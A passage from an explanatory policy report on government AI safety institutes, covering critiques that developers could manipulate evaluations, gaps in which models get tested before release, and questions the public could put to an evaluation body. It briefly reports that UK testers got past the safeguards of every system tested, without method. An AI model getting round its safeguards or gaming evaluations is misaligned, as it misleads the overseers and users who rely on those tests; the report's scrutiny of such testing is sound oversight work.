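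Some critics worry that government testing makes models seem safer than they are. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that companies could easily manipulate common tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. One of them, Andrew Strait, supported investing in evaluations but said policymakers should be "wary about basing policy decisions on them alone", according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. The researchers also wanted regulators to have the power to block releases that appeared unsafe.

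Governments may have their own reasons to want a model to do well in an evaluation. A government that plans to rely on a model has less reason to publicise the model's weaknesses. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from February 2025, interpreted UK AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence.

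This criticism applies only partly to UK AISI, which does not certify models as safe, keeps some methods secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, and has reported getting past the safeguards of every system it tested. Without government tests, companies would still advertise their own tests. But a customer may see only a line in a launch announcement saying that the government tested the model. Researchers could measure the effect of that line by showing one group the announcement with it and another group the announcement without it, then asking both how safe they think the model is.

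### Which models the tests leave out

Nobody outside government can calculate what share of widely used models an evaluation body tests before release, because the UK government will not say which models it has tested. Coverage of general chatbots in Britain and the United States is probably high when measured by use, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have all worked with government testers. But these testers cover only a tiny share of all available models, since Hugging Face alone hosts more than a million.

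Narayan said that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release. If so, the Australian AISI tests frontier models only after they are public, and its findings can help regulators and users but cannot change the launch.

Early testing has a large gap, because no Chinese developer appears to have given any of the three bodies a model before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models. British and American testers have examined several of these, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but apparently only after release, when it was too late to fix the copies people had downloaded.

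For child safety, the worst gap is in small image tools. Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee that UK AISI's focus includes child sexual abuse. But an institute that chooses models mainly by capability will rarely test an old image generator or a "nudify" app, which makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. The makers of such apps also have little reason to sign a voluntary agreement.

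An overall coverage figure could hide the fact that untested models account for most of a particular harm. If tested models accounted for 95% of chatbot use but only 10% of AI-generated child abuse images, the 95% figure would be almost irrelevant to child safety.

Evaluation bodies could reduce the gap without testing every tool. Many small tools use the same few open-weight image models, so testing a new model before release could help protect against many later products. Testers could also sample existing tools every few months, choosing them by downloads and complaints. They could check whether each tool will undress people in photographs, using pictures of consenting adults, and pass the results to regulators and app stores.

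### Questions for an evaluation body

Some of the public record already exists. AISI lists its publications by date and subject, including a June 2026 test in five languages of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. Its officials also gave evidence to MPs on 13 October 2026, just after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions about how they work with the institute, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

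Outsiders can also learn from the questions that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, sent to Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how confident the government was that developers tested models properly before release. She also asked what officials had done about a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funding agency whose chair had taken a job with Anthropic. Onwurah set a two-week deadline and promised to publish the reply.

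| Question | Published record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which models did the body test before release, in which versions, and for how long? | A register of tests, updated at each launch, which readers can compare with the developer's own documents |
| How many serious faults remained at launch? | Yearly totals by severity, showing which fixes the testers confirmed |
| How many of the findings were new to the developer? | Totals from the sealed lists of known faults |
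| Which later incidents involved models the body had tested? | An incident register, with a review of what each test covered |
| Which widely used models and tools did the body leave out? | A yearly coverage statement that includes open-weight models and image tools |
| Who could influence the findings? | The access agreements, a register of staff interests, and a list of changes that developers or ministers requested |
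| Has anyone independent checked the answers? | An auditor's report and transcripts of evidence to legislators |
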